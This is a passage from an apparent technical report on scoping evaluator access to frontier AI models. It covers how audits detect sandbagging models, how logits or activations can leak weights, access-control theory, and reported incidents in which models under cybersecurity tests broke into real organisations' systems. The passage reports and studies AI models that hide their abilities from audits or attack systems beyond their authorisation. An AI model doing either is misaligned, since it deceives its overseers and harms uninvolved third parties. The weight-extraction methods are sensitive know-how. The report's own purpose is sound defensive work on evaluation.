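Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits by the end of 100 training examples. The first gets there after one example, so its excess description length is 2 + 99 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.1 bits over the 100 examples, so its excess description length is 100 × 1.1 − 100 × 0.2 = 90 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably already had the ability and only had to learn that the task called for it.

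Donoway and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. When they shuffled the answers in the training data, the measure fell to nearly zero, so it does not simply reflect the amount of training. When they first taught a model a related skill, the information it needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The measure depends on the training algorithm, so an evaluator has to use the same algorithm when comparing models.

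Some abilities fall between those a model already has in latent form and those that fine-tuning teaches it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models learned medical term codes sooner when they already had more latent knowledge of them. Whether the distinction matters depends on who will have access to the model. If the public will get the weights or a fine-tuning service, abilities that outsiders can easily teach the model are a risk as well as latent ones. If the public can only send text, the latent abilities matter most.

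### Detection results by type of access

The blue team in the auditing game classified one of the five models correctly when it was not allowed to train them. In a second phase, Taylor and colleagues gave the team another 80 person-hours and let it fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations written by a stronger model. The team mostly used one demonstration per task and classified two models correctly.

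Individual judgments changed more than that small net gain suggests. Cedar, the sandbagging model that had fooled the team, improved sharply after one demonstration, and the team raised its estimated probability of sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared an honest model it had wrongly suspected. But it missed Oak, the other sandbagger, which it had previously identified. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools, and the team ran out of time to set up training for those. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement on the challenges and lowered its suspicion. Later analysis found that one demonstration of a hacking challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

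Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that training on problems outside the locked domain did little to unlock it. An evaluator therefore needs to supply demonstrations of the exact task being tested, and fine-tuning access has to last long enough to prepare them.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one demonstration of the right task brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it also improved some honest models. The honest model Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13, so some of the gain from training was not hidden ability. This ambiguity matters less in a test of dangerous abilities, because the developer mainly needs to know how high the score can go. Taylor and colleagues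 caution that models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than models trained to respond to a password.

Another question is whether writing activations could replace fine-tuning. In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. They found that the first and last could work and steering failed, and that only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. That is how Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, describe the earlier result, which they partly overturn. Instead of shifting an activation vector h by a fixed amount, as ordinary steering does, their method sets its component along a direction v (a vector of length one) to the value t that it has when the model answers honestly:

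h ← h − (h · v)v + tv.

The difference matters because the lock acted like a switch. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, then jumped. On eleven password-locked models of up to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

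To find v and t, the method needs examples of the model answering honestly. The main experiments obtained them with the password, which an auditor does not have. Le and colleagues suggest that an honest prompt or a few honest examples could replace the password. The method also failed on models protected by circuit-breaking, another name for the representation rerouting that Che and colleagues' attacks overcame. For now, the right to write activations is a less demanding substitute for the right to fine-tune only when the evaluator can get honest examples and the model has no such protection.

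### When a substitute is enough

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to bring out a model's abilities: prompting a helpful-only model, which lacks refusal training, and fine-tuning for the specific ability. Prompting is more convenient because the same helpful-only model serves for many tests. It is enough if refusals are the only obstacle, but it may not help if the model underperforms without refusing. When the blue team trained the two sandbaggers not to refuse, refusals fell almost to zero, but neither model improved and most of their scores declined. Some earlier studies did unlock models' abilities this way, using training data closer to the tests. A helpful-only model that the developer built separately might also behave differently from one retrained by an evaluator.

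An earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before a given stage of training, can show what that stage suppressed. The original Llama's 70% shows what the unlearned versions were supposed to have lost. The auditing game's rules barred the blue team from working out which original models it was testing, because comparing scores with the originals would have made the task too easy, but a real auditor has no reason to accept that restriction. A checkpoint will not reveal abilities that the model gained later or was already hiding when the developer saved that checkpoint. It also cannot show how easily an outsider could restore a suppressed ability in the released model.

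The closest substitute is for the developer to fine-tune the model with the examples, learning rate and number of steps the evaluator specifies, then let the evaluator query the result. This gives almost the same evidence if the evaluator can adjust the specification and try again, which the blue team did by training for many passes and keeping the version that scored highest. A single run with a badly chosen learning rate could make a capable model look weak, and the developer has no incentive to fix the mistake.

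The evaluator must also be able to tell that the training took place. A simple way to check is to include a harmless invented fact in the training data and ask the derived model about it, although this would not prove that the developer used every example. Unless the job runs in an enclave, the developer also sees the evaluator's test material and could train its next model on it, which would soon make the test worthless.

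### Dividing the right to fine-tune

Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that de facto white-box access allows. The developer can restrict this access further by granting only part of it. The table illustrates how the general idea of a privilege applies to the experiments above, and is not a published proposal.

| Privilege | Tests that need it |
|---|---|
| Supply training data | All tests that fine-tune on demonstrations; the data should match the task under test |
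| Choose the loss function or reward | Tests where the evaluator can judge answers but not write them; the standard loss is enough for demonstrations |
| Train an adapter | Most searches for latent abilities; checks on whether customers' fine-tuning weakens safety |
| Train all weights | Worst-case tests of models whose weights will be public or might be stolen |
| Read the loss on each training example | Separating latent from taught abilities |
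| Query the derived model | All of them |
| Read the derived model's internals | Comparing activations before and after training, for example to validate a probe |
| Export the derived model | None of the tests described here, if the developer's servers can run them |
| Keep the derived model after the test | Resolving a dispute about the result, if nobody can repeat the training |

An adapter is a small set of new numbers that the program adds to the existing weights. In LoRA, the usual kind, a weight matrix W becomes

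W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 16 × 16 matrix in microgpt, the narrowest adapter has 16 + 16 = 32 numbers, compared with 256 in the matrix itself. Training changes only A and B.

Training very few parameters can be enough to bring out a latent ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. An evaluator looking for a latent ability can therefore usually start with an adapter. A worst-case estimate needs both adapters and full fine-tuning. In Che and colleagues' tests, each did better on some models, and the result for 64 of 65 models depended on taking the better of the two.

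Checks on customers' fine-tuning need fewer privileges. Tlaie and Farrell describe comparing a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning. An evaluator can do this by training an adapter on ordinary customer data through the service customers use, then querying both versions.

A grant of fine-tuning access should list the loss function separately because a reward is often a program. To repeat the expert-iteration experiment, the developer would have to run the evaluator's scoring code on thousands of the model's answers, which is a much larger commitment than accepting a file of examples.

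### Ownership and deletion of derived models

An evaluator's training run must not change the model that customers use. The training program should be able to read the production weights but write only to a new location. An adapter makes this easier because the original weights stay unchanged, and the derived model exists only when the server combines them with the adapter. For full fine-tuning, the server has to copy the weights first. In either case, the developer can check for changes by comparing cryptographic hashes of the production weights taken before and after the run. A hash is a short fingerprint that, for practical purposes, always differs if the weights have changed. The derived model also needs its own name, so that the server cannot send a customer's request to it by mistake.

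The derived model may be more dangerous than the original. The attacks on the rerouted Llama raised its score from 26% to 66%, restoring most of the knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed. *TamperBench* (2026) describes misuse of such altered models as an increasingly urgent risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can both fine-tune a model and access its safety classifiers could learn how to bypass its protections, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

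A fine-tuned model should not inherit the original model's list of users. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, it starts with no users, and the grant adds them by name. The grant has to specify these users before training begins, because each run creates an object that did not exist when the developer wrote the policy, and unrestricted creation of objects can make some questions about a policy undecidable.

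The grant should also name an owner, who decides on requests to use the derived model and is responsible for deleting it. The developer is the natural owner because the model contains its weights. But the evaluator's confidential test material has also shaped the model, and a developer that could query it freely might learn what the test covers. Requiring both parties to approve any new user would protect each from the other. A grant could state, for example, that the developer's security team owns the adapter, that two named evaluators may query it, that nobody may export it, and that the server deletes it on 30 June.

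The blue team compares versions from different points in training, which leaves behind several derived models besides the final one. Some of these may be as capable as the version the team chose, so the owner has to delete them along with the final model, any merged copies and the backups.

Even after a fine-tuned model is deleted, someone could make it again. Donoway and colleagues describe two people who start with identical models and training inputs and agree on an algorithm. If one sends the other the training answers, the second can rebuild the first's finished model without receiving its weights. An evaluator who has kept the training examples and settings can do much the same while the right to fine-tune lasts, so that right should end no later than the deletion date. A later reviewer who is newly granted the right to fine-tune can also use the examples and settings to repeat a disputed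 test, apart from small differences in the hardware's arithmetic, so nobody has to store the dangerous model in the meantime.

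## What each privilege can expose

A developer that knows which privileges a test requires must still judge the risks of granting them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of evaluator access contributes to each kind of harm.

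### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, some in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and others individually. The participants came from AI companies, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society. The matrix covers only closed models and leaves out access by government regulators.

The table has seven risk categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by training another model on its outputs (distillation). Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation covers lasting changes such as backdoors, while a jailbreak gets around the safety training without changing the model. Accidental exposure involves no attacker. Stolen credentials and access that continues past its authorised period make all the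 other risks worse. An eighth column, weaponisation, covers real-world harm that may result.

Hurel and colleagues count six types of access in their summary and seven in the main text. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A dash marks a combination they did not rate.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
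|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
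| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings measure how much each kind of access contributes to an attack, not how much damage the attack would do. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. Queries rate high for jailbreaks because people jailbreak models by querying them, and reading internals rates high for theft because the weights are among the internals. Although both are rated high, a developer would much rather suffer a jailbreak during a test than lose the weights.

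Hurel and colleagues conclude that the right to change internals carries the most risk. This fits the fine-tuning experiments, in which a few training steps undid a model's safeguards. However, the "medium" rating for theft in that row is based on the assumption that someone steals the altered weights, which is unlikely if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

The rows are also broad. "Reading internals" includes both the activations of a single layer and the complete weight file, so a developer relying only on the ratings would treat requests for the two alike.

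Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Their examples mostly come from outside model evaluation. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Google supported the project, although the paper does not necessarily represent its views. Google has an interest in the ratings because it decides what evaluators may see of its own models. The evaluators who took part also have an interest, because they need access to do their work.

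### What output numbers reveal

The risk of theft through queries is better documented than most of the others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that ordinary customers of OpenAI could recover some of a model's weights from the numbers that its API returned. (An API is an interface through which programs send queries.)

The small model microgpt shows why this is possible. Its last step multiplies a list of 16 numbers by a weight matrix W to produce 27 logits. Whatever the prompt, the logits are a combination of the same 16 columns of W. Someone who collects the logits for many prompts will find that 16 of the lists are enough to reconstruct all the others, and can infer that the model's width is 16. In symbols, if the columns of H are the hidden lists and the columns of Q are the logits, then

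Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ 16.

Large models have the same structure, with a width of several thousand and a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. An attacker can also recover W from the logits, but with its columns mixed by an unknown 16 × 16 matrix. The attacker cannot undo the mixing without seeing the hidden lists.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers could use this setting to push a few tokens at a time into the top five and reconstruct the full set of logits.

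With OpenAI's permission, researchers extracted the final layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that extracting those models' final layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those of GPT-3.5. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 at about 4,096.

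Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. In an accompanying post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they explain that the method probably cannot extract deeper layers. A transformer applies non-linear operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero, between its weight matrices, and even one such operation stops the method from working.

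Google and OpenAI responded by restricting queries that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable. In 2025 some APIs still had the setting, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), which used log-probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts. By July 2026 the specific queries that Carlini and colleagues had used were gone from major models, as Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*

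Boyle and colleagues also tried to hide the width by adding noise to the logits. Fresh noise on every query failed because an attacker can repeat the query and average the results. Multiplying the logits by random factors made the model's output much worse and still did not hide the width. The order of the tokens was enough to reveal the width, which was still detectable after the researchers replaced the logits with random numbers sorted into the same order. Their preferred defence distorts the logits and then adds noise computed from the model's hidden state with a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise.

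That defence would be awkward for an evaluator who needs accurate log-probabilities, because they cannot average out the noise either. A better option may be to return exact values but fewer of them. Carlini and colleagues' method needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model's hidden dimension, while an evaluator scoring a four-option question needs only four. Returning values for at most 100 tokens per prompt would therefore block the method on any large model without affecting the test. On a public API, an attacker could get around such a limit by opening many accounts, but a developer knows which accounts belong to its evaluators and can count their requests together.

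Limits on log-probabilities do not prevent imitation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, treats training a cheaper model on API outputs as a separate line of work. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes spending under $300 to imitate commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. An evaluator's ordinary queries carry this risk too. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them.

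### Privileges that add up to the weights

An evaluator who can read activations may see both the inputs and the outputs of a weight matrix, which Carlini and colleagues could not. Suppose part of a layer computes y = Wx, where W is a 2 × 2 matrix, and the evaluator observes that the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3) and that (1, −1) gives (1, −3). The evaluator can then calculate all four weights without reading them directly. Half the sum of the two outputs is (2, 0), the first column of W, and half the difference is (1, 3), the second column.

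The same works at any size. If x has n numbers, the evaluator needs n independent inputs. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹.

Recovering a matrix with 16,384 inputs takes 16,384 independent readings, or somewhat more to average out rounding errors. The non-linear operations that stopped the API attack don't prevent this, because the evaluator reads the numbers on both sides of each matrix and can solve for one matrix at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes how to recover small networks layer by layer from their outputs alone, but that approach does not scale to commercial language models. Much of the difficulty is in working out the hidden values, which an evaluator with broad activation access can read directly.

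Other combinations of privileges have the same effect:

- An evaluator who can read the final activations and the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary can work out the output matrix, apart from a shift that makes no difference to the predictions.
- An evaluator who can write the input of a matrix and read its output can set the input to (1, 0, 0, …) and get the first column back, then repeat this for the others.
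- Gradients obey a similar equation, ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂y, so reading them on both sides of a matrix also reveals W. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which access to gradients was enough to copy a two-layer network almost exactly.

Narrower access avoids this problem, because a probe that reads one layer at one point sees either the input or the output of a given matrix, but not both. Reading activations only at the boundaries between layers is an intermediate case. Each layer contains several matrices and non-linear operations, which linear algebra alone cannot separate. The evaluator could still train a substitute for each layer on the recorded inputs and outputs, though it is unclear how well this would work on a large model.

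This is a problem for de facto white-box access, which Casper and colleagues intended to prevent evaluators from copying the parameters. An evaluator who may run any process on the model could compute W and return it, so the developer also has to control which outputs the evaluator receives. A policy that forbids reading the weights but allows reading every activation is inconsistent. The developer has to check what each new privilege would reveal when combined with the evaluator's current and past privileges, and with those of any other evaluator who might share data with them.

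### A ceiling on what can leave

A developer may not think of every dangerous combination of privileges, so it can also limit the total data that leaves its servers. This works because nobody can extract more information than they receive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits on outbound traffic and names Anthropic as a company that uses them to protect its weights.

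Take a model with one trillion parameters of one byte each, so that the weights fill 1 TB. Suppose that it has 100 layers, and that the activations at each layer are 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. An evaluator who reads one such list at every layer receives

16,384 × 2 × 100 = 3,276,800 bytes,

or about 3.3 MB, for each token. After about 305,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels, the evaluator has received as much data as the weights contain. If the developer's server instead returned one two-byte probe score per token, the same text would produce about 0.6 MB. The table compares these with some other privileges.

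| Data returned for each token | Size | Tokens needed to match 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 500 billion |
| Log-probabilities of four named tokens | 8 bytes | 125 billion |
| Activations at one layer | 33 kB | 31 million |
| Logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 | 200 kB | 5 million |
| Activations at 100 layers | 3.3 MB | 305,000 |

These figures are upper bounds on leakage, not estimates. An evaluator who has received 1 TB of activations has not necessarily learned the weights, since much of that data reflects the text the model was processing. Leakage comes closest to the bound when an evaluator can solve for the weights with linear algebra. Recovering an n × n matrix this way takes n outputs of n numbers each, which is exactly as many numbers as the matrix contains.

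Access far below the ceiling can still be unsafe, because some secrets are very small. The width of this model, 16,384, fits into two bytes. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) similarly finds that when data is hidden in a model's replies, a very low leak rate can slow the theft of the weights but not prevent the theft of small secrets. The ceiling also has to be well below the size of the weight file, because an attacker can compress the weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed weights about sixteenfold with little loss of performance.

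A data limit is most useful for separating requests that the RUSI matrix puts in the same row. A limit of 1 GB per audit, a thousandth of the file, would allow probe scores for 500 million tokens but activations at all 100 layers for only about 300 tokens. The limit has to cover the whole audit because a daily limit would let an evaluator with lingering access accumulate the rest.

### Harm through the test environment

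The risks described so far concern the developer's secrets, but evaluations in 2026 also harmed uninvolved companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Just over a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). After that disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs.

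All three incidents involved environments built by Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking skills. In the exercises, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. A third model, which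 Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, but for now the public account is mostly the company's own.

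None of these attacks required access to weights, activations or log-probabilities. The models had tools and an open network connection, and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. Hurel and colleagues, writing before the disclosures, considered only risks in which people play a part. Their row for tools and environment has no rating for weaponisation or accidental exposure, the two columns closest to what happened.

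In access-control terms, the model under test is also a subject, and it can use whatever the evaluator's machine can reach. A grant therefore has to limit the model's privileges as well as the evaluator's. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to block internet access by default, except for the connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. The prompt must state which systems are off limits, and a monitor must end any run that crosses those limits.

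Some tests need internet access, so it can't always be blocked. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. For such a test, the grant has to list the systems the model may contact, and the network has to block connections to all others.

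## Specifying least privilege with matrices, roles and attributes

A list of the systems a model may contact is one row of an access matrix, the standard way to record who may do what in a computer system. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described the matrix in general terms. Lampson wanted it to support proprietary programs that customers could call but not read, and he also gave the harder case of a program that runs test cases against a proprietary database. Evaluators of a private model are in much the same position.

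### The access matrix

The matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and the cell M[s, o] holds the rights subject s has over object o. (Lampson called the matrix A and its rows domains. Later authors write M[s, o].) The example matrix below is for two evaluators who may read one layer's activations and fine-tune the model on the developer's servers.

| | Weights | Layer 40 activations | Training service | Derived model |
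|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer (developer) | own | own | own | own |
| Ana, lead evaluator | – | read | submit | query* |
| Ben, evaluator | – | – | – | query |
| Ana's probe script | – | read | – | – |
| Training service | read | – | – | write |

The asterisk is Lampson's copy flag, which lets Ana pass on her right to query the derived model. She has given Ben the right without the flag, so he cannot pass it on. Lampson added the flag because a faulty program could otherwise give away access that its user had lent it. The owner of an object may add any right to that object's column.

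Ana's probe script has its own row with a single right, so a bug in the script cannot start a training job even though Ana can. The training service has a row too, because it reads the weights, which neither evaluator may do. The evaluators' empty cells under "Weights" therefore protect the weights only if the service never returns them, regardless of which job is submitted.

Lampson noticed that under these rules nobody can stop a subordinate from cooperating with a third party, "for example, from cheating on a test". A second evaluator could therefore give Ana's script more access, and two privileges that are harmless separately can reveal a weight matrix to a party that holds both.

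### How rights can spread

The matrix records current rights. To find out what those rights could become, the developer also has to write down the rules for changing them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, expressed such rules as commands. A command checks that certain rights are in certain cells and then carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In their notation, slightly simplified, the evaluators' policy might contain these two commands:

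```
command FINETUNE(evaluator, officer, service, model)
  if submit in M[evaluator, service] and own in M[officer, service]
  then create object model
       enter own into M[officer, model]
       enter query* into M[evaluator, model]
       enter write into M[service, model]

command SHARE(evaluator, colleague, model)
  if query* in M[evaluator, model]
  then enter query into M[colleague, model]
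```

Fine-tuning adds a column to the matrix and enters rights in it. SHARE then spreads those rights. The developer wants to know whether any sequence of commands could give someone a right they should not have. Harrison and colleagues called this the safety question and proved that it is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

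Harrison and colleagues' proof uses the access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a subject, the symbol in that cell is a right the subject has to itself, and ownership links each cell to the next. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine is a command that checks and changes these rights. When the machine runs past the end of the used tape, the command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can predict for every access policy whether a given right will appear.

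Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that whether a subject can ever gain a right over an object is undecidable even when all three are named. A developer would ask the question in this form, for example whether Ben can ever read the weights.

Neither of the two commands above enters a right to the weights, so no sequence of them can give Ben that right. The theorem only rules out a checker that works for every policy a developer might write.

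A developer also has to decide whom to trust in the analysis, because the answer is trivially "unsafe" if the security officer can hand over the weights. The check should keep the officer's row in the matrix and assume only that the officer starts no commands. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting trusted subjects before the check, but Li and Tripunitara point out in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* that this is a mistake, because other subjects can still use a trusted one as an intermediary. In the example, deleting the officer would make FINETUNE impossible and hide everything that follows from it.

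### Restrictions that make the question decidable

*The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) reviews the restrictions under which a program can always answer the safety question, and adds a more useful one based on types. As an illustration, the table applies these and two others to fine-tuning.

| Restriction | Speed of the check | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Each command takes only one step | Slow in the worst case | A command can create a derived model but cannot also give anyone rights to it |
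| No command creates anything | Slow in the worst case | The developer sets up a fixed number of empty slots for derived models in advance |
| Commands only add rights, and each checks only one cell | Varies | FINETUNE does not qualify, because it checks two cells |
| Commands only add rights, objects have permanent types, and creation never runs in a circle | Slow in the worst case; fast for a simplified version | The service accepts original models but not derived ones |
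| Only the commands of the Graham–Denning scheme, an early system of ownership | Fast | Whoever creates a derived model owns it at first and may transfer it |

Sandhu's restriction suits evaluators best. Every object gets a type that never changes, such as "evaluator", "original model" or "derived model". The developer draws an arrow from each type involved in creating an object to the new object's type. If the arrows never form a cycle, the safety question is decidable. Allowing evaluators to fine-tune a derived model again would add an arrow from "derived model" back to itself, which is a cycle. The developer can avoid this by giving each generation its own type and stopping at, say, the third.

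To run the check, the program first creates one object for every possible combination of parents, which is enough because objects with the same parents are interchangeable under the rules. It then applies the remaining commands until the matrix stops changing. A right that is missing from the final matrix can never appear.

This method assumes that nobody ever deletes a right. Sandhu argues that the analysis can ignore most revocations because someone could reverse them. The method also cannot represent a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, such as permission for ten training runs. Ignoring that limit is conservative, because the check then covers more sequences of commands than the evaluator could carry out.

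Li and Tripunitara showed that an algorithm can decide safety for the Graham–Denning scheme in time cubic in the input's size, even though subjects can keep creating objects. They dispute the common view that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their objects. The undecidability comes from letting a policy's author define arbitrary commands. A developer that keeps to a small, fixed set of commands can allow fine-tuning and still reliably check whether the policy is safe.

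The matrix has a more serious gap for AI models, because an evaluator can work out some weights from activations without ever holding a right to read them. The developer can close this gap for known methods by treating inference as another command:

```
command DERIVE(evaluator, input, output, weights)
  if read in M[evaluator, input] and read in M[evaluator, output]
  then enter read into M[evaluator, weights]
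```

Here the policy would have to specify which inputs and outputs belong to which weight matrix. The command only adds rights, so it fits Sandhu's method, but it cannot cover an extraction method that nobody has discovered.

### One request under roles and attributes

Few organisations maintain a separate row for every person. Most use role-based access control, which attaches privileges to roles and assigns people to those roles. Suppose the role "interpretability auditor" may read activations at every layer of three models, each with 100 layers. On 12 March, Ana's script requests activations from layer 40 of version 3. Ana has the role, so the system allows the request. It would also allow a request for layer 41 or another model, or the same request in December if nobody had removed her from the role. Her probe test needs only four layers (a middle layer and the final layer of both the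 tested model and a reference model), but the role gives her access to 300.

Granting more permissions than needed is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Charnock and colleagues' three access levels work like nested roles. Each level includes everything in the one below, so an evaluator at the second level who needs only log-probabilities also gets the right to fine-tune. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by saying that companies can pick individual access types from the underlying list.

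*Attribute-based* control looks at the details of the request instead. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), who wrote the US government's definition, describe it as checking attributes of the subject, object and operation, and sometimes of the environment, against rules. For Ana, the rule could allow a request if

- the task is "sandbagging probe" and the operation is "read",
- the model is version 3 or the reference model,
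- the layer is 40 or 100, and
- the date is no later than 30 June.

The March request passes, but the layer 41 request and the December request fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that least privilege for AI agents has to cover the arguments of each call and the amount of data returned, as well as the choice of tool.

With attributes, a reviewer can no longer see at a glance what Ana may do. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, note that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, and that finding one user's permissions may require running a large set of rules in the exact order the system uses. Once designed, roles make it easy to see who can do what, but designing them can take months, and a pure role system may need thousands of them to handle conditions such as the time of day.

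Kuhn and colleagues recommend combining the two, with rules that can only reduce what a role allows:

permitted = P ∩ R,

where P is the set of privileges in the user's roles and R the set that the rules allow. With four stable attributes and six changing ones, the combination needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules instead of 1,024 of either. It also helps with the safety check. If the role as a whole reveals no forbidden weights, no narrower version of it can, so the developer has to check only the role. For Ana, a role limited to the four layers, with a rule for task and date, would be better than the broad auditor role.

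Organisations often build roles from records of past permissions, but *PRISM* (2026) points out that new AI agents have no such record, and that a record does not show which permissions a task needed. Both points also apply to a new evaluator. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for roles because nobody could reassign a person's permissions for every task. It argues that software can now do this for agents, whose tasks arrive as machine-readable text. To scope an evaluator's permissions in the same way, an audit plan would have to list its tasks just as explicitly.

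### The cheapest sufficient grant

Given such a list, least privilege becomes an optimisation problem. Each task t has one or more sufficient sets of privileges, any of which is enough to complete it. Each privilege p has a price c(p) that reflects its risk. The developer looks for the grant G that minimises

Σ c(p), summed over all p in G,

subject to two conditions: G contains a sufficient set for every task, and nobody can derive a forbidden privilege from G.

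The sufficient sets should come from experiments where possible. *SkillScope* (2026) tests whether an AI agent's skill has more privileges than it needs by changing the execution and checking whether the task still works. An evaluator could similarly rehearse a test on an open model, withhold one privilege at a time, and check whether the test still finds a planted problem.

Consider an audit with five tasks:

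1. Look for a hidden objective.
2. Measure scores on short answers precisely.
3. Search for prompts that cause failures.
4. Detect awareness of being tested.
5. Detect hidden abilities.

The prices below are invented, and so are the assumptions about which activations would be enough for tasks 4 and 5.

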